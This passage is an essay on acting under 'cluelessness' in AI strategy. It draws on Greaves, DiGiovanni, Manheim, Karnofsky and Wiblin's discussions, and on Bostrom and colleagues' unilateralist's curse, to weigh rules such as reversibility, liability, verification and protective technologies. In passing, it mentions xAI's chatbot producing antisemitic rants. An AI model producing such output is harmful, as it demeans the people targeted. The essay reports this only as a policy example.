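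In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides, and they don't mirror each other. Greaves describes a choice between two actions where:

- We have some reasons to think the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better.
- We have other reasons to think the same of the alternative.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. The effect on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the child. We can't treat the two sides as equal, because the reasons for thinking the world has too many people are different from the reasons for thinking it has too few.

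Many choices about AI look like this. Wiblin gives the example of whether to concentrate AI development in a few closely regulated projects. Fewer projects would make it easier to prevent one from losing control of its AI, but would also make it easier for a small group to dominate everyone else. Karnofsky thinks most things that touch policy move the world toward one of these risks and away from the other, and that even technical research can do so by changing what policymakers think is possible.

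Greaves allows that the right response may be to settle on a best guess and act on it. She also explores holding a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any single one. Suppose an AI law would do either some good or an equal amount of harm, and the evidence supports only a range of 40 to 60 per cent for the chance that it helps. If the good counts as +1 and the harm as −1, the law's expected value ranges from −0.2 to +0.2. Greaves considers a liberal rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, you may either support the law or not. She also considers a restrictive rule, which permits an option only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. This rule forbids both supporting the law and not supporting it, although you have to do one or the other.

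### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Greaves's problem arises when we know the arguments and can't weigh them. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, argues that we face something worse, because we don't know many of the possible outcomes. A gambler doesn't know how a die will land but can list its six faces. Someone working on AI can name an outcome such as "AI takes over", but this covers futures that differ enormously in how good or bad they are, and other outcomes may never have occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. His argument is roughly:

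- Premise 1: To prefer one action on impartial grounds, which count everyone's interests wherever and whenever they live, we need some basis for expecting that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would judge it better.
- Premise 2: If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such basis.
- Premise 3: Our picture of the consequences is that coarse for any pair of actions.
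- Conclusion: We have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, an earlier part of the same series, DiGiovanni (2025) concludes that we can't compare strategies in this situation. A strategy may look better under some reasonable ways of filling in the missing details and worse under others, and any choice between those ways is arbitrary. He supports Premise 3 of his argument partly with the record of people who try to improve the far future, who keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. Something similar happened in AI safety, where by Landau-Taylor's account the people who worried about a race in 2013 expected the wrong kind of race.

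The conclusion applies only to impartial reasons for acting. DiGiovanni thinks we can still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

Critics have attacked each premise. Some argue that we should treat unknown consequences as cancelling out if we don't know whether they are good or bad, as Greaves does in the case of the old lady. DiGiovanni replied that learning of a new consequence should change what we expect of the ones still unknown, so we can't assume an exact balance. A commenter answered that we should then correct our estimates in the direction of the new evidence. DiGiovanni responded that the evidence points in several directions and it is unclear what the overall correction should be.

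A more promising objection is that people can guess better than chance. Good forecasters do so on difficult geopolitical questions, even though they can't list every way events might unfold. DiGiovanni points out that they can check those forecasts, whereas nobody has ever checked a guess about an action's total consequences. He is right about the far future, but his reply is much weaker against a forecast of an AI law's effects over the next decade.

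*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects to Premise 3 because it is unclear when a picture is good enough for a best guess and when it is so coarse that we should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about missing details. This test is reasonable, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary. *A case for ignoring unawareness* proposes a practical way around the problem by preferring simple, robust arguments. This would give people a method, but they would still need a reason to think that simple arguments are better guides to the far future.

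The dispute is still open. In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on DiGiovanni's series. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the related contest attracted 76 essays, but the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is weak evidence that his argument withstood the critiques.

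### Can anyone steer the long-run future?

In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) raises a narrower doubt, that if humanity survives, we have very little idea how to make its distant future better. His reasons are that societies become harder to predict over centuries, most interventions would help in some futures and do harm in others, and nobody has experience of guiding a civilisation for thousands of years.

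Manheim makes an exception for preventing extinction. He thinks we know its most plausible causes and have at least some ways to reduce the danger, if only by not creating it. His doubt therefore counts against trying to decide which values AI should promote for the next million years, but not against trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Some AI policies fall in between, such as a treaty that divides control of AI between states.

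Commenters gave Manheim examples of people who had deliberately changed the future for the better, including campaigners for the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and nuclear treaties. These cases suggest that people can do lasting good by changing a law or custom in their own time. They cover at most a few centuries, so they don't refute his claim about thousands of years, but few AI interventions need to work for that long. Another commenter suggested that AI could help people build institutions that last much longer than past ones. That would make it easier to influence the distant future, but also harder to undo mistakes.

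### Reasons to act anyway

Someone who accepts Karnofsky's odds can still argue that the stakes justify acting. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a million, and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million change in that risk equals 8,000 lives in expectation. The project's expected benefit is 2 per cent of that, or 160 lives saved, which is a lot of good for one project. If the chance of lowering the risk were only 50.1 per cent, the expected benefit would still be 16 lives.

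This calculation assumes that the possible harm and benefit are equally large. With a 51 per cent chance of helping, a harm 5 per cent larger than the benefit would make the expected value negative. Nobody can estimate the harm or the benefit that precisely, and larger stakes don't help because they increase both. So the argument works only for people who trust that the odds are slightly better than even and have no reason to think the harms are typically larger. Karnofsky himself says that doubt about whether AI work helps or harms makes the case for it much less decisive than many of his colleagues believe.

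Karnofsky is more confident about safety work as a whole. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of safety work would be only 51 per cent likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed, because a larger sample has less noise. If 101 independent projects each have a 51 per cent chance of helping, the chance that most of them help is 58 per cent. It rises to 74 per cent with 1,001 projects and 98 per cent with 10,001. But if the projects share a mistaken assumption, adding more repeats the mistake. A funder can guard against this by supporting people who disagree with one another.

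A second reply is to judge an intervention by the effects we can foresee over the next few decades. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so people can want to prevent it without caring about the next billion years. Judging by near-term effects avoids much of DiGiovanni's argument, because people can check some forecasts about the near future. Karnofsky objects that people who want a modest but reliable benefit should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animals instead. This is sound advice for someone who mainly wants to avoid doing harm, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to vote on an AI bill. People who consider only the next few decades also still disagree about whether delaying AI is good or bad.

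The third reply is that doing nothing is also a choice, with consequences just as hard to foresee. If OpenAI's founders had stayed at their old jobs, that would also have changed the future. This is correct, and since DiGiovanni's conclusion applies equally to all actions, including inaction, cluelessness is no special reason to stay out of AI. But the reply isn't a reason to act either. Doing nothing also frees money and time, so a person has to compare an AI project with the best other use of them.

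### Prefer steps that people can undo

People who want to influence AI cannot be certain that their efforts will help, but they can try to avoid the mistakes of earlier efforts. A common rule is to prefer reversible steps, which favours a reporting law over a new company.

Being able to stop a harmful effort can make it worth trying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an effort has a 40 per cent chance of a benefit of 1 and a 60 per cent chance of a harm of 3. If nobody can stop or undo it, its expected value is −1.4. If people always notice the harm and stop after a fifth of the damage, the expected value rises to 0.04, just enough to make the effort worthwhile. If they notice only half the time, it is −0.68. Relying on people to stop harmful efforts therefore works well when the effects show up quickly, as with a badly designed safety test, and poorly when the effect is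 a slow change in the pace of AI development.

Karnofsky is sceptical of reversibility as a guide to policy. People at a company or charity often try to keep their options open when they don't know what to do. He argues that doing this in politics gives the choice to a future government whose aims nobody knows, so it isn't neutral. For example, officials who gained emergency powers to shut down AI systems might later use those powers against their opponents. DiGiovanni has a related doubt about leaving the problem to better-informed people in the future, because we can't predict what they would do with the resources or powers we left them.

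Reversibility also weakens commitments. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had kept the right to revise its policy. Before holding back, a rival may want assurance that the other side won't change its mind. The rule is therefore more useful for experiments, such as a trial of a new auditing method, than for agreements between competitors.

### Change what rivals stand to gain

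Goodwill has been an unreliable basis for restraint, so another rule is to make restraint serve developers' own interests. Liability requires developers to compensate people their systems harm, so a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even if its rivals are careless. Verification lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, so that those who comply don't lose out to those who cheat. There is some evidence for both ideas. States have kept to agreements more reliably when others could detect a breach, and the AI companies' pauses in 2026 followed incidents that exposed them to lawsuits.

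Liability works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. A pandemic could easily do more damage than even Anthropic or OpenAI is worth, and owners of a bankrupt company would not pay the rest. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Legislators could require insurance or impose large penalties for near misses, though insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Liability could also lead companies to hide faults if admitting them made lawsuits more likely to succeed.

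Verification may let inspectors learn secrets that help a rival, and a check that is easy to fool could create false confidence. Protecting AI from sabotage could also remove a reason for caution. Wiblin described a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, in which China and the United States avoid an arms race partly because each fears that the other has sabotaged its AI. Karnofsky thinks better security could have this effect, but that frightened governments might also race despite the risk of sabotage.

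Karnofsky disagrees with part of the reasoning behind the rule. According to Wiblin's summary, he thinks many AI developers want to race, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma where everyone would like to slow down. If he is right, assurance that their rivals will stop won't persuade these developers to stop too, though liability might still make them more careful.

Karnofsky would rather find precautions that burden companies so little that they have little reason to refuse them. He says animal welfare campaigners could sometimes get a company to promise to stop using caged hens by sending ten protesters, because the change helped the animals a good deal and didn't cost the company much. He hopes Anthropic can test safety measures until they are easy enough to adopt that other companies take them up in a race to the top. Wiblin pointed to xAI as a counterexample, since it kept operating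 and hiring despite the bad publicity after its chatbot produced antisemitic rants. Karnofsky has an interest in believing that his employer's approach works, but his view is plausible for measures that really are a small burden. A delay of many months isn't, so somebody would still have to change companies' incentives to get one.

### Favour protective technologies

Another rule is to speed up the technologies that protect us, which applies Dafoe's idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive. Researchers call this differential technology development. For example, governments could pay for faster vaccine production and better detection of new diseases before AI makes it much easier to design a pathogen. Nobody has to persuade a competitor to stop, and better vaccines would be useful even if AI never made pathogens easier to design.

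It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI system that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Whether it does more good than harm depends on who gets it first and how quickly people install repairs. Training on human feedback, a method for making AI safer, also made it easier to sell. Protective measures, like seat belts, may also encourage people to take greater risks.

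It also matters how many companies have to adopt a protection before it works. Karnofsky gives the example of ten companies with equally capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, a foreign government can still steal one from the other seven, so the world gains little. But if three protect their models from sabotage and the other seven don't, the world still has three reliable sources of AI. He has been thinking about emphasizing protection from sabotage more, since each company that adopts it makes the world somewhat safer.

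He is generally optimistic about defence. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, he says, yet most societies keep order because the police and the people who support them have more resources. Similarly, he expects that if most AI systems are reasonably safe, they will usually be able to contain the others. Biological weapons may be an exception, since one person with help from the least careful company's model could do enormous damage. Technology to protect against them has to work even when some companies refuse to cooperate.

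### Don't act alone when peers disagree

In 1859, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story to illustrate the harm that can result when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement.

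In their model, everyone wants to do good and nobody is biased, but each person makes an independent error in judging whether an act would help. If the act is harmful and each of N people has a probability p of mistakenly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five people and a 20 per cent chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong. If they all accepted a majority vote, the result would be very different:

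| People who could act | Chance of the harmful act if anyone may act alone | Chance if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 11 | 91% | 1% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the bias. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or follow an existing law. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 similarly waited for a joint decision. A person who can't consult the others can still demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, with a typical error of 1, the only person who could act should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above 0. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

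The same mathematics applies when any member can block a good act. Five people who each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it will block it 67 per cent of the time. Requiring everyone to agree would therefore reduce harmful acts but block too many helpful ones. Any AI treaty that needed every major power's signature to take effect would face this problem.

The numbers hold only if people make errors independently. People who worry about AI often read the same books and know one another, so they may make the same mistakes. If all five were always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful act would fall to 20 per cent, but a vote would not lower it further. Asking two strangers who are likely to object is therefore more useful than asking five friends.

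History also provides some evidence against the rule. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues admit that lone dissidents have often been responsible for progress, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that authority may once have suppressed independent action so strongly that a little more independence was useful. They also suggest letting people affected by a decision vote on it too, in which case many members of the public might have voted for Ellsberg to publish.

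Who votes is especially important in AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judged a project harmful may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can is biased in the project's favour. A vote among frontier developers on whether to build a more powerful model would leave out most of the people who had decided against building one. But no existing body can organise a vote of everyone the decision affects, so a government or a group of governments would have to represent them.

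The rule restricts a new AI company more than a company that wants to pause. One group of founders can add a competitor to the race whatever everyone else thinks, but one company can't stop the race by pausing. A careless campaign is more like starting a company, because it can turn politicians against campaigners who never agreed to it. Others may not follow the rule, though. If everyone who fears AI refuses to start a company without wide agreement, investors who don't share that fear can still start one. Tallinn and Altman both reasoned much this way.
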